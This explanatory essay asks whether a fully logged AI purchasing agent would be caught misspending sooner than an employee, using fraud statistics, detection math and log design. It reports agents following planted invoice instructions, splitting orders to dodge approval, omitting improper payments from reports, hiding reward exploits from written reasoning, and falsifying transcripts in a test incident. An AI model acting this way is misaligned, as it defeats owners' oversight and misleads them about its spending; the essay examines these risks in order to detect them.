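# Would a fully logged AI agent be caught misspending sooner than an employee?

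## What has to happen before misspending is detected

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks. It can search the web, edit files, send messages and, if someone gives it a payment card, buy things. Employees who can buy things sometimes misuse their employer's money, often for a long time before anyone catches them. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the median fraud had lasted twelve months when someone found it. An agent works entirely through software, so its owner can keep a log, which is a stored record of the agent's instructions, written reasoning, tool calls, results and payments. A complete log includes every action the agent took through the systems its owner gave it. Whether an organisation would catch a completely logged agent misspending sooner than an employee depends on what happens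 after the logging.

### Company cards for agents

The US financial technology company Mercury announced dedicated cards for AI agents on 11 August 2026 (Mercury, 2026). According to its help page, *Agent cards*, a person creates a virtual card in the app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent fetches the card number, expiry date and security code through a programming interface and enters them at an online checkout, with no person involved. Mercury suggests using the cards for vendor payments, flights, online advertising and software subscriptions. The agent cannot raise its own limit, unfreeze its card or fetch the number of a card that isn't assigned to it. The company that owns the account is responsible for the agent's purchases, as it is for an employee's purchases on a corporate card. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, the company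 can also restrict merchants and spending categories, and the card declines purchases outside those rules.

Such controls limit how much an agent can spend and, to some extent, where, but they do not determine whether a purchase within those limits is proper. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish an agent's system access from its actual authority, and a card limit is part of access. A $5,000 limit allows a $900 software licence whether or not the firm needs it. Tighter cards reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Each card in Ramp's *Agent Cards*, a competing product, works for one purchase from one merchant, up to the requested amount, and expires within twelve hours. But the agent itself requests the card, so the cap does not stop it from picking the wrong merchant.

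### Three schemes

Spending misconduct here means that a person or an AI agent uses an organisation's money against its rules or interests and conceals or misdescribes that use. Three schemes illustrate the term.

The first is an invoice from a fictitious vendor. AGA's *Billing Schemes*, a guide for government accountants, describes the usual shell company as little more than a post office box and a bank account. The employee who set it up submits ordinary-looking invoices from it and keeps the payments. Most of these invoices are for services, because a missing service is easier to hide than a missing delivery. An agent that approves and pays vendors can also send money to a company that does no work, for instance because someone outside the firm has induced it to.

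A purchase from a real vendor can also serve the buyer instead of the employer. When an employee puts a private purchase on the company card, AGA notes, the payment looks like the proper settlement of a company debt. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a purchase that helps it finish its task by means its owner never allowed, such as extra computing capacity booked under another heading. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* describes a similar case, in which an agent paid network fees with worthless test tokens from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

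The third scheme is splitting a large purchase to stay under an approval limit, and here the individual payments may all be for things the organisation wants. The US Army's purchase-card rules, under the heading *Split Purchases*, define a split as "the intentional breaking down of a known requirement" to stay within a limit. In one of their examples, a cardholder receives a request for $6,000 of goods on Monday and orders them. On Wednesday the same customer asks for another $5,000 of goods from the same vendor, and the cardholder orders those too. Together the orders come to $11,000, above the general federal micro-purchase threshold of $10,000 that applied until October 2025, when it rose to $15,000 (Federal Register, 2025). The rules allow both orders because the cardholder did not know of the second request when placing the first. Had the cardholder known, the same two payments could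 have been a prohibited split, so the payments alone cannot show whether the cardholder broke the rules.

### Intent, and the same loss without it

Fraud, unlike loss, depends on a person's state of mind. ACFE counts only "deliberate" misuse of the employer's resources for personal enrichment. As *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) summarises section 2 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person who makes a false representation commits fraud only if they act dishonestly, know that the representation is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend a gain for someone or a loss, or the risk of one, for someone else.

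These definitions fit AI agents poorly. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system can perform a forbidden act but, because it is not sentient, cannot have the guilty mind that criminal law normally requires. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that intent-based rules might therefore shield the use of AI programs from liability, and they propose objective standards of conduct instead. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think the problem is less serious than it looks. They argue that courts routinely infer and impute intent, and have never treated it as simply a fact about someone's inner life. On their view, courts can attribute an agent's conduct to the identifiable people behind it.

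That dispute is about who should bear the blame. For detection, a behavioural definition of intent is more useful. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates one from Ward and colleagues, in which an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would have found the alternative policy just as good if the outcome had been guaranteed. Suppose an agent needs forty laptops costing $18,000 in total, but orders above $10,000 require approval, so it places two orders of $9,000. If it would have been equally content with a single order that was certain to go through without approval, then it split the order to avoid approval. If it would have split the order anyway because the supplier had only twenty laptops in stock, then avoiding approval was not its reason. An organisation that still has the same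 model and inputs can come fairly close to rerunning the agent's work with the approval limit removed, which is impossible with an employee.

An agent can also cause the loss with no such reason at all, and there are three obvious routes:

- **A badly specified goal.** *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, taxes and fees included, and a hypothetical one that enters a bidding war and pays far more than its user wanted.
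- **A planted instruction.** An outsider puts text where the agent will read it, say in an invoice or on a web page, and the agent follows it as though its owner had written it. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026) warns of attackers manipulating agents' access, and quotes a technology executive who expects people to widen an agent's permissions to solve one problem and then forget to narrow them again.
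- **A mistake.** Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An agent reconciling a financial firm's ledger hit a corrupted value, tried over and over to repair it, and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour. No attacker was involved.

The comparison with employees covers only spending that was concealed or misdescribed, as in the definition above. That limit suits a question about detection, because concealment and misdescription are what a reader of the records has to see through. It excludes the eggs and the cloud bill, which were bad spending but truthfully described, so anyone who looks at the bill can see the problem. It includes a payment to a fictitious vendor that an agent makes because of a planted instruction. It also includes an order that an agent splits because its owner told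 it to avoid delays, if the agent then logs the halves as two unrelated needs. A mistake counts only if it leaves behind a false description of an improper purchase.

Auditors have looked beyond fraud before. GAO's *Auditing and Investigating the Internal Control of Government Purchase Card Programs* (2003), an audit guide from the US Congress's audit office, calls for safeguards against "fraudulent, improper, and abusive purchases". However, including more than fraud makes the agents' side of the comparison broader than the employees' side, because ACFE does not count a clerk who pays a false invoice in good faith as a perpetrator. A fair comparison has to match cases by scheme and by what the records contain, regardless of blame.

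### From the record to someone who acts

Detection means that someone able to act recognises misconduct as misconduct. Five things have to happen first, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. A system records the payment.
2. A person, a rule or a random draw selects that record for checking.
3. A person or a program reads it.
4. The reader recognises that the payment is wrong.
5. Someone able to act takes up the finding.

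Employee fraud seldom seems to go undetected because transactions weren't recorded. The Arizona Auditor General's *Fraud Prevention Alert* calls billing schemes especially hard to detect because the payments go into the books as if they were legitimate expenses. In ACFE's data on concealment, perpetrators created fraudulent physical documents in 39% of cases but deleted or omitted transactions in the accounting system in only 12%, so false records were more common than missing ones.

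Selection and reading both failed in a case described in an audit of purchase cards at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, a cardholder bought sixteen hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and, 22 minutes later, another sixteen from the same vendor at the same price. A split purchase like this is easy to spot when someone checks the records. The auditors blamed approving officials for not monitoring cardholders adequately.

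Recognizing misspending can require facts that no payment record contains. In a case from the Journal of Accountancy, an investigator became suspicious of a vendor named SJR Enterprises because some of its invoices had no folds, as if nobody had ever mailed them, and because the phone book did not list it. Comparing vendors' addresses with employees' home addresses, and then checking the business's registration at the courthouse, settled the matter. New payment standards for agents leave the same gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show what information each participant received, which helps in a dispute, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), it does not help when the agent buys something its owner did not approve.

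The fifth link is easy to forget. A warning in an inbox that nobody opens leaves the organisation where it was.

For a single improper payment, the probability of detection is the product of the five steps:

P(detected) = P(recorded) × P(selected | recorded) × P(read | selected) × P(recognised | read) × P(taken up | recognised)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each factor also assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In an illustrative case, the log is complete, so the first factor is 1.0. The firm checks a random 2% of its purchases, so the second is 0.02. Reviewers read everything they select, so the third is 1.0. They recognise half of the improper payments they read, so the fourth is 0.5. Someone always follows up, so the fifth is 1.0.

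1.0 × 0.02 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.01

About 1% of improper payments are detected, and better logging cannot raise that rate by recording more payments, because all of them are already recorded. A firm that went from recording half its payments to recording all of them would have raised its detection rate from 0.5% to 1%. If it could also check every purchase equally well, the rate would reach 50%.

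The calculation slightly understates the value of logs, because a log can hold information that makes misspending easier to recognise. Ramp (2026) says that its system logs the data an agent used, the reasoning behind each decision, the policy version in force and every approval. If this vendor's claim is true, a reviewer has far more information than a card statement provides. Mercury lists much less on its own side: the amount, merchant, date and certain records of requests for card details. Even the more detailed log raises the fourth factor only for payments that someone selects and reviews.

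### A firm with 10,000 purchases a month

The example throughout is a hypothetical firm that makes 10,000 purchases a month, of which 5 are payments to a fictitious vendor and the rest are proper. The number of purchases is large enough to make review laborious, and agents may well bring real firms closer to that situation. PYMNTS expects agents to produce transaction records that look just like an employee's, at a volume that no manual review process was built to handle.

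A 2% check covers 200 purchases a month. That sample contains an average of 0.1 fictitious payments, so in most months the reviewers have nothing to find. Each of the month's five fictitious payments has a 1% chance of being detected, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The cumulative chance exceeds 50% only in the fourteenth month, which is no better than the year that a typical employee fraud lasts. This assumes that accepting one payment doesn't make a reviewer more likely to accept the next. In practice a reviewer who accepted the vendor's March invoice will probably accept an identical one in April, which makes the wait longer.

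The delay has a price:

loss = monthly loss × months undetected

ACFE puts the typical loss from billing schemes, which include fictitious vendors, at $6,400 a month. For the example firm, that would be five payments of $1,280 each month. The firm would lose $89,600 if the scheme ran for fourteen months, compared with $6,400 if it were detected after one.

Assuming a constant monthly loss is reasonable for a cautious employee but riskier for software. The ledger agent in Churchill's account lost nearly eight times that monthly amount in under an hour. A monthly limit on a card caps the monthly loss on that card, but an agent that stays within the limit can keep paying the fictitious vendor until someone discovers that the vendor does not exist.

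## How employee fraud is found, and how long it lasts

The twelve-month figure for employee fraud comes from ACFE's 2026 study, an online survey of certified fraud examiners conducted from July to September 2025. Each examiner described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who the perpetrator was. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The cases come from 143 countries and territories, but 43% of those with a known region are from the United States and Canada. The median loss was $104,000.

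### Who notices

The table shows how the victims first detected these frauds, and how long the frauds found by each method had typically lasted.

| Method of first detection | Share of cases | Median duration (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 |
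| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |
| Other | 5% | not given |

Tips have been the most common way of finding fraud in every edition of the study since 1996. In the latest edition, 43% of cases began with a tip. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employees' tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds, and tips from customers and vendors up to 14%. Customers and vendors therefore found nearly as many frauds as internal auditors did.

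An older study of a different kind of fraud suggests the same. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They concluded that employees, the media and industry regulators detected much of the fraud, and that detection did not rely on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Access to information and the prospect of a reward each made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle.

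Much of the success of tips probably comes from tipsters knowing things that payment records don't show. A colleague may know that the consultant on an invoice never came to the office, and a vendor may know that the firm that beat it to a contract has no staff. Vendors and customers can notice an agent's odd purchases too, but an agent that works alone has no colleagues to notice them.

Employees' behaviour can also reveal fraud. In 84% of ACFE's cases, the perpetrator had shown at least one of twenty behavioural warning signs. The most common was living beyond one's means (39%), followed by financial difficulties (29%), an unusually close association with a vendor or customer (17%) and an unwillingness to share duties (12%). An agent has no salary or debts, so the first two signs don't apply to it. Of the four signs, closeness to a vendor has the most obvious counterpart in an agent's records,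 which is a run of payments that favours one supplier.

The loss of these signs is easy to overrate. The examiners described people they already knew to be guilty, and the study has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom also have money troubles. If 10 of a firm's 1,000 employees were committing fraud and 30% of the honest ones showed at least one sign, a manager who investigated everyone with a sign would investigate about 8 fraudsters and 297 honest people. Fewer than 3% of those investigated would be guilty. The signs are more useful for deciding whose records to read first than for recognising fraud.

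### How long the frauds last

The median duration was 18 months in the 2016 edition and fell to 12 by 2022, where it has stayed. In the 2026 study, a third of the frauds were found within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that ran for more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million.

Billing schemes lasted a median of 14 months. ACFE counts both invoices from a shell company and invoices for an employee's private purchases as billing schemes, so that median is the closest benchmark for two of the three schemes described earlier. The study has no category for split purchases. Expense reimbursement schemes, in which an employee claims inflated or invented business expenses, lasted 18 months. They cost the victim $1,900 a month, compared with $6,400 for billing schemes and $9,400 for all frauds together.

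The fraudster's rank affects how long a fraud lasts at least as much as the type of scheme does. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. An agent with a capped card that its owner can freeze has authority closer to a clerk's than to an executive's, so 8 months is probably a fairer benchmark for it than 12. The managers' 14 months may be a better benchmark for an agent that both approves and pays vendors. The study does not break down duration by scheme and rank together, so it doesn't show how long false invoicing by a clerk typically lasts.

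### Do active checks find fraud faster?

ACFE says that active methods, meaning deliberate efforts to look for fraud, can uncover it up to four times faster than passive ones. This matches the extremes in the table, which are 6 months for surveillance and 24 for notification by law enforcement. Organisations with particular controls also tend to report shorter frauds. With a formal reporting channel, such as a hotline or web form, the median was 11 months (12 in another chart in the same study), compared with 17 without one. With proactive data monitoring it was 9 months instead of 16, and with surprise audits 8 instead of 16.

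These are correlations, and there are several reasons not to read them as the effect of the controls.

Organisations that have a control differ in other ways from those that don't, including in size. Among victims with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline and 58% monitored their data proactively, compared with 24% and 17% of smaller ones. In the same study, frauds lasted 12 months at organisations with a code of conduct and 18 months at those without one, although a code of conduct doesn't examine any transactions. Median losses were 36% lower at organisations that offered employees support, such as counselling for family or financial problems. Codes and counselling may help a little, but it's more likely that well-run organisations have all of these controls and also catch fraud sooner for other reasons.

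The methods also catch different frauds. Reconciliation finds schemes that make two sets of records disagree when they should match, and it can find them at the next monthly close. When the police tell an organisation about a fraud, its own checks have often already missed it, so the fraud has almost inevitably lasted a long time.

Each median also includes only the frauds that the method caught, so a method can have a short median and still miss most frauds. For example, 100 frauds might occur at firms that all run the same monitoring software. If the software flags 3 of them in month 7, and colleagues and auditors find the other 97 in month 12, the median for automated monitoring is seven months. A firm that bought the software because of that median would see hardly any change in how long its frauds last. The actual medians for the fastest methods come from few cases, about 70 for a method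 that caught 3% of the 2,402 frauds and about 50 for one that caught 2%.

ACFE itself sometimes reads too much into such comparisons. It reports that 71% of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud had received fraud awareness training, and concludes that training makes employees more than twice as likely to submit such a tip. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees. If training had no effect at all, about two-thirds of the tipsters would still have received it. Dividing each group's share of the tips by its share of the organisations gives a ratio of about 1.2:

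(71 / 67) / (29 / 33) ≈ 1.2

Active checks may still speed up detection, because a surprise audit makes someone read records that would otherwise go unread. An organisation could measure the effect by introducing surprise audits at randomly chosen branches and comparing them with the rest.

### Spending records already exist

Recording a transaction does not seem to be enough to expose misconduct quickly. An employee's card payments, invoices and expense claims all leave records, yet expense schemes last the second-longest of any type in ACFE's study, behind only financial statement fraud at 24 months. Thefts of cash kept on the premises are the shortest, at 9 months, and they need not involve a transaction record at all.

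Skimming and cash larceny allow a closer comparison. In skimming, an employee steals an incoming payment before anyone enters it in the books. In cash larceny, the employee steals it afterwards. Both had a median duration of 12 months and a median loss of $45,000. The cases may differ in other ways, but there is no sign that recording the payment made the theft easier to catch.

A likely explanation is that someone counts cash. If $500 is missing from a safe, the next person to count it can tell that money is gone without knowing why. A false expense claim leaves the books balanced, so someone has to recognise that the claim itself is false.

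Software may have been checking many of these records. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, a separate survey, found that 82% of organisations use at least one kind of data analytics against fraud, and roughly half use anomaly detection or automated rules. In the study of cases, 49% of the victim organisations had proactive data monitoring in place when the fraud occurred, but automated monitoring was the first to detect only 3% of the frauds. Even if all of those detections were at organisations with proactive monitoring, software was the first to detect only about 6% of the frauds there (3 / 49).

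That 6% probably understates the software's contribution. An alert can prompt an internal auditor to look, and the examiner may then credit internal audit. Software may also stop some schemes so early that they never become any examiner's largest case. Still, frauds at the organisations with monitoring lasted a median of nine months, so employees often had months to steal even where software was checking the data.

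There are three objections to applying this evidence to AI agents.

**Expense fraud is small.** Employers lose $1,900 a month to a scheme, and it may last 18 months because nobody pays much attention to a loss that size. That possibility weakens the comparison between expense claims and cash, although cash thefts were nearly as small, at $2,200 a month, and were found in half the time. It doesn't affect the comparison between skimming and larceny, where the monthly losses were equal.

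**Ordinary spending records don't include the spender's reasoning.** An expense claim might read "client dinner, $180". It doesn't include the employee's decision to invent a client, or the conversation in which a friend agreed to supply the receipt. An agent's log can include the equivalent of both. If an agent writes that it is splitting an order to avoid approval, a reader doesn't have to infer the motive from two payments. Very few employers have records like this for their employees, so the employee data can't show how much difference they would make.

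**Many of the employees' records were false.** Perpetrators fabricated physical documents in 39% of cases, altered them in 33%, and destroyed or withheld them in 19%. They created false electronic documents in 28% and altered genuine ones in 28%. They entered fraudulent transactions in the accounting system in 19% and altered existing transactions in 14%. These figures overlap because one fraud can involve several methods. Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. An agent has fewer opportunities to falsify or destroy records if separate software writes its log and keeps it out of the agent's reach.

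The last objection is stronger for some schemes than for others. If an agent splits an order, a log it cannot alter will show both halves and the request behind them. But if it pays a fictitious vendor, the log will contain an exact copy of a false invoice, which is roughly what an employer's accounts department has today. Knowing how long the 11% of frauds without concealment lasted would help, since their records were presumably accurate, but ACFE publishes only their share.

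The employee evidence therefore strongly suggests that a record of spending is not enough to catch fraud early. It is much weaker evidence that an agent's fuller log would do no better.

### The frauds nobody found

ACFE's study relies on reports from fraud examiners, so it omits fraud that nobody detects. It therefore cannot show what share of fraud organisations catch, or how long fraud lasts when undetected cases are included.

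The sampling also distorts the twelve-month median in both directions. Examiners reported their largest case, so the study over-represents costly frauds, which tend to last longer, and this raises the median. A false taxi receipt that a manager spots after a week is unlikely to appear. The study also omits frauds that are still undetected, such as a scheme that has been running for six years, and this lowers the median. The net effect is unknown.

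The examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year. This is professional opinion, and ACFE acknowledges that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable. Estimating undetected fraud from data requires a sudden, large increase in scrutiny of a group of organisations that had no reason to expect it.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to study how fraud is detected. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, along with journalists and investors, had strong reasons to look for similar fraud at those companies. The researchers counted frauds that began before the scandal and came to light after it, and compared former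 Andersen clients with other companies.

The estimate needs two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than anyone else's. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. For the other companies, the share with a detected fraud is then

P(fraud) × P(caught | fraud)

and for former Andersen clients it is

P(fraud) × 1

Dividing the first by the second cancels P(fraud), which nobody can observe, and leaves the probability that a fraud is caught in normal times. Dyck says in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that there was three times as much detected fraud at the former Andersen clients, which implies a detection probability of about one-third. The paper's best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). The estimate varies with the definition of fraud,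 from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts.

Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption that Andersen's clients were typical, which may sound doubtful given the firm's reputation. On eight measures of actual or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. The researchers could not test whether the new scrutiny exposed every fraud. If it exposed only 80% of them, the detection probability would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, so one-third is an upper bound as long as Andersen's clients were typical.

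The figure does not transfer to small spending fraud. It concerns alleged misreporting by listed companies with more than $750 million in assets, in cases that settled before any court ruled on intent. The detection rate for spending fraud may be lower, because the short sellers and class-action lawyers who look for misreporting have no interest in a $1,280 invoice from a fictitious vendor. But it may be higher, because a company loses money directly when an employee pays a false invoice, so its managers want to find out, whereas managers who inflate their own company's results want to hide it.

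Even so, the estimate shows how misleading a median from caught cases could be. Suppose organisations catch one-third of spending frauds too, and the caught ones last a median of twelve months. They would then catch 100 of every 300 schemes, about 50 of them within the first year. The chance of catching a given scheme within a year would be about 17%, and the median scheme would never be caught.

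A firm can test its checks on an agent by planting harmless imitations of misconduct in the agent's records, and it will then know about every one that its reviewers miss. ACFE's twelve-month figure leaves out every fraud that employers missed, so comparing it with the firm's test result will make the agent look harder to catch than an employee even when the two are equally easy to catch.

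## What an agent's log shows and what it leaves out

An agent's log can hold much more about a purchase than an expense claim does, including the request behind it and every page the agent opened. RAND's guide *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists the main material in its title. But different parties write different parts of the log, and some parts are much better evidence than others.

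### Six layers of one purchase

An agent consists of a language model and ordinary software around it. The model produces text, some of which is tool calls, structured requests such as "pay this invoice from this account". The software carries out each request and returns the result to the model. It also stores the request and the result if the owner has set it up to do so. The payment then passes through a card issuer or bank, which keeps its own records.

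| Layer | Who writes it | What it proves | What an employee leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The owner, a colleague or another agent | What someone asked the agent to do | An email or purchase request, unless someone asked in person |
| Written reasoning | The model | That the model produced this text before acting | Almost nothing, apart from an occasional note on a form |
| Tool calls | The model writes them and the surrounding software stores them | Which actions the agent attempted, and in what order | Login records and the accounting system's change history |
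| Tool results | The tool, or the author of whatever the tool fetched | What information reached the agent, but not whether it was true | Emails and attachments, with little sign of which ones the employee read |
| Payment authorisation | The card issuer or bank | That the payment passed the limits in force at that moment | The same record |
| Settlement | The banks | How much money moved, when, and to which merchant or account | The same record |

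The two payment layers are the hardest for an agent to falsify, but they are no better than the records an employer already has for its staff. The advantage of logging an agent comes from the four layers above them.

That advantage is largest for split purchases. In the Army's example, a reviewer could not tell from the payments alone whether the cardholder knew of the second request when placing the first order. An agent's log records when each request arrived, so a reviewer can check this. If both requests reached the agent on Monday morning, and it looked up the approval limit before placing two orders just below it, the reviewer has good evidence of a prohibited split without reading the agent's reasoning.

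### A fictitious vendor in each layer

A fictitious vendor is harder to spot. For example, one of the example firm's five monthly $1,280 payments could go to a fictitious vendor that someone added to the firm's list of approved vendors before the agent started work.

Suppose an agent is told to pay invoices that match an approved vendor and are below $5,000, and it pays one from a fake consultant. In its reasoning, the agent notes that the name matches and the amount is below the limit. Its tool calls open the invoice, look up the vendor and submit the payment. These return a tidy invoice for "site consulting" and a vendor entry marked as active. The bank authorises the payment because the account has enough money and no rule forbids it, and the settlement record shows the right amount going to the account on the invoice. All of these records are accurate, but they look just like the records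 of a payment to a real consultant.

Security software is also unlikely to notice misspending. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent paying a vendor twice uses a real employee or system login, so security tools register an authorised user doing an authorised task.

The log is more useful if the scheme began while the agent was at work. If an outsider hid an instruction in an invoice, the tool result that delivered the invoice contains the hidden text, and a tool call adding a new vendor follows soon after. If the agent invented the vendor, the log contains a bank account number that appears in no earlier instruction or tool result. With a complete log, an investigator can therefore often find out where the account number came from. An employer has no such record of an employee setting up a shell company at home.

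In the harder case, where the vendor was on the list all along, exposure depends on records from outside the agent's work. Three are especially useful:

- **Vendor registration.** A public company register can show whether the vendor exists, when it was founded and who runs it. A courthouse registration check helped to settle the SJR Enterprises case. But a fraudster can register a shell company, so a valid entry doesn't clear the vendor.
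- **Bank account ownership.** A bank may be able to confirm whether the name on an account matches the name on the invoice. The firm can also compare the account with those it uses to pay salaries. This catches an employee who uses a personal account, but not one who has opened an account in the shell company's name.
- **Proof of delivery.** Someone who neither sent nor paid the invoice confirms that the goods arrived or the work took place. For consulting, that might be the manager who supposedly received the advice.

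Proof of delivery is probably the strongest of the three tests, because a registered shell company with a real bank account can pass the other two without doing any work. It is also the hardest to obtain when the invoice is for services.

These checks are more practical than sampling payments because a firm can run them on vendors. If the example firm adds 40 vendors a month, checking each one when it joins the list takes 40 checks, compared with 200 for the 2% sample of purchases. The 40 checks would include any new fictitious vendor, while the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the five payments in a given month. Vendors already on the list would need a separate one-off check.

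### Activity outside the log

Even a complete log of an agent's actions, like an employee's records, leaves out the supplier's own dealings. If the agent buys from a real but overpriced supplier, the log will not show that the supplier is paying a manager to keep the contract.

A newer problem arises when one agent relies on another. Suppose a purchasing agent asks a second agent to confirm that a consultant did the work, and the second agent replies "confirmed". The purchasing agent's log contains the reply, but any basis for it would be in a separate log, which may belong to another department or company, or may not exist.

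Even a well-resourced investigation can have an incomplete record of what several agents did together. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says these datasets missed a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack.

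In an ordinary company, some agents may be missing from the logs entirely. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year, although 68% reported high confidence that they could see the agents they had. A survey that Microsoft commissioned from Hypothesis Group put the share of employees who had used unsanctioned agents for work at 29%, but the respondents were data security professionals, so that figure may be partly an estimate of what colleagues do. Neither survey shows how many of these agents could spend money. If an employee gives a private agent the company card number, the firm's only record of the agent's purchases is the card statement, which is the kind of record it already has for purchases by staff.

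### Written reasoning and the actual reason

An agent's written reasoning can leave out what drove its choice, so it doesn't prove wrongdoing or rule it out. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it reflects the factors that led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. One kind of hint presented the answer as information the model had obtained through unauthorised access. Claude's reasoning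 mentioned that hint 41% of the time, and R1's did 19% of the time.

The same researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This is the more worrying result for spending, because an organisation might well reward a purchasing agent for finishing quickly and so unintentionally reward it for avoiding approvals.

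Other evidence from 2025 is more reassuring. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that gives plausible reasoning for answering yes to both is justifying an answer it reached in some other way. They found this in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on.

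These results probably differ because the tests did. A model can use a hint without working anything out, so it can easily leave the hint unmentioned. A scheme with several steps, such as splitting a purchase of forty laptops into orders below $10,000 each, may be harder to carry out without writing some of it down. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found agents that joined the attack while recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Still, the 2025 experiments used models that are now old and questions unrelated to money. A few candid agents in 2026 also do not establish how often purchasing agents would be candid.

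For a reviewer, a written admission is strong evidence against the agent, but innocent reasoning is only weak evidence in its favour. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a pair of orders is an improper split. Suppose also that an agent making an improper split reveals its reason 25% of the time, roughly as Claude did with the hints, and that an agent with a legitimate reason never appears to confess. After reading innocent reasoning, the reviewer should lower the probability only slightly:

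P(improper | innocent reasoning) = (0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.077

The suspicion falls only from 10% to 7.7%, so a reviewer who closes the case at that point trusts the agent's own account far too much.

A better test is to rerun the purchase several times without the approval limit. This requires a log of the model version and everything the agent received, but it doesn't require the agent's reasoning, which some AI companies only summarize for customers.

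### Records the agent can change

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the log. METR and Redwood evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale.

The transcripts came from agents that had joined an unsanctioned effort to cheat on a test, so this finding is not an estimate for purchasing agents. A bookkeeping agent has no obvious reason to behave like that. But the finding shows that we can't assume a log is accurate just because software produced it.

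The usual protection is append-only storage. A separate service stores each log entry as it occurs and blocks changes and deletions until a set retention period ends. The agent has no account on that service that would let it change these rules.

Many such systems also chain the entries together. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the text changes the string. The service computes a hash for each entry from its contents and the previous hash:

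hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes the amount in entry 40, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person with full control of the storage could recompute the whole chain, so a careful organisation regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside that person's control, such as its auditor.

Append-only storage keeps a log entry from being changed or deleted, but only after the storage service receives it. If entries are numbered before they are sent, a gap in the numbers shows that one was lost in transit, but an action that was never logged leaves no gap.

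A firm can expose such an action through reconciliation, which means comparing the log with records that the agent cannot write to, above all the bank's list of settled payments. If the log has 10,000 payments for the month and the bank has 10,003, three payments bypassed the log. If the log has a payment of $900 and the bank has $1,900, the log is probably wrong. Software can check every payment this way every day at little cost, and the comparison doesn't require understanding what the firm was buying.

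Comparing the log with the bank's list would not expose the five fictitious payments, because they appear in both with the same dates and amounts. To catch them, the firm has to check the log against proof of delivery, which the agent must not be able to write either. Many firms would find it convenient to let the purchasing agent also maintain the vendor list and mark deliveries as received, but an agent with those permissions could confirm the delivery for its own false payment. For the same reason, accountants have long assigned the ordering, receiving and payment of goods to different employees.

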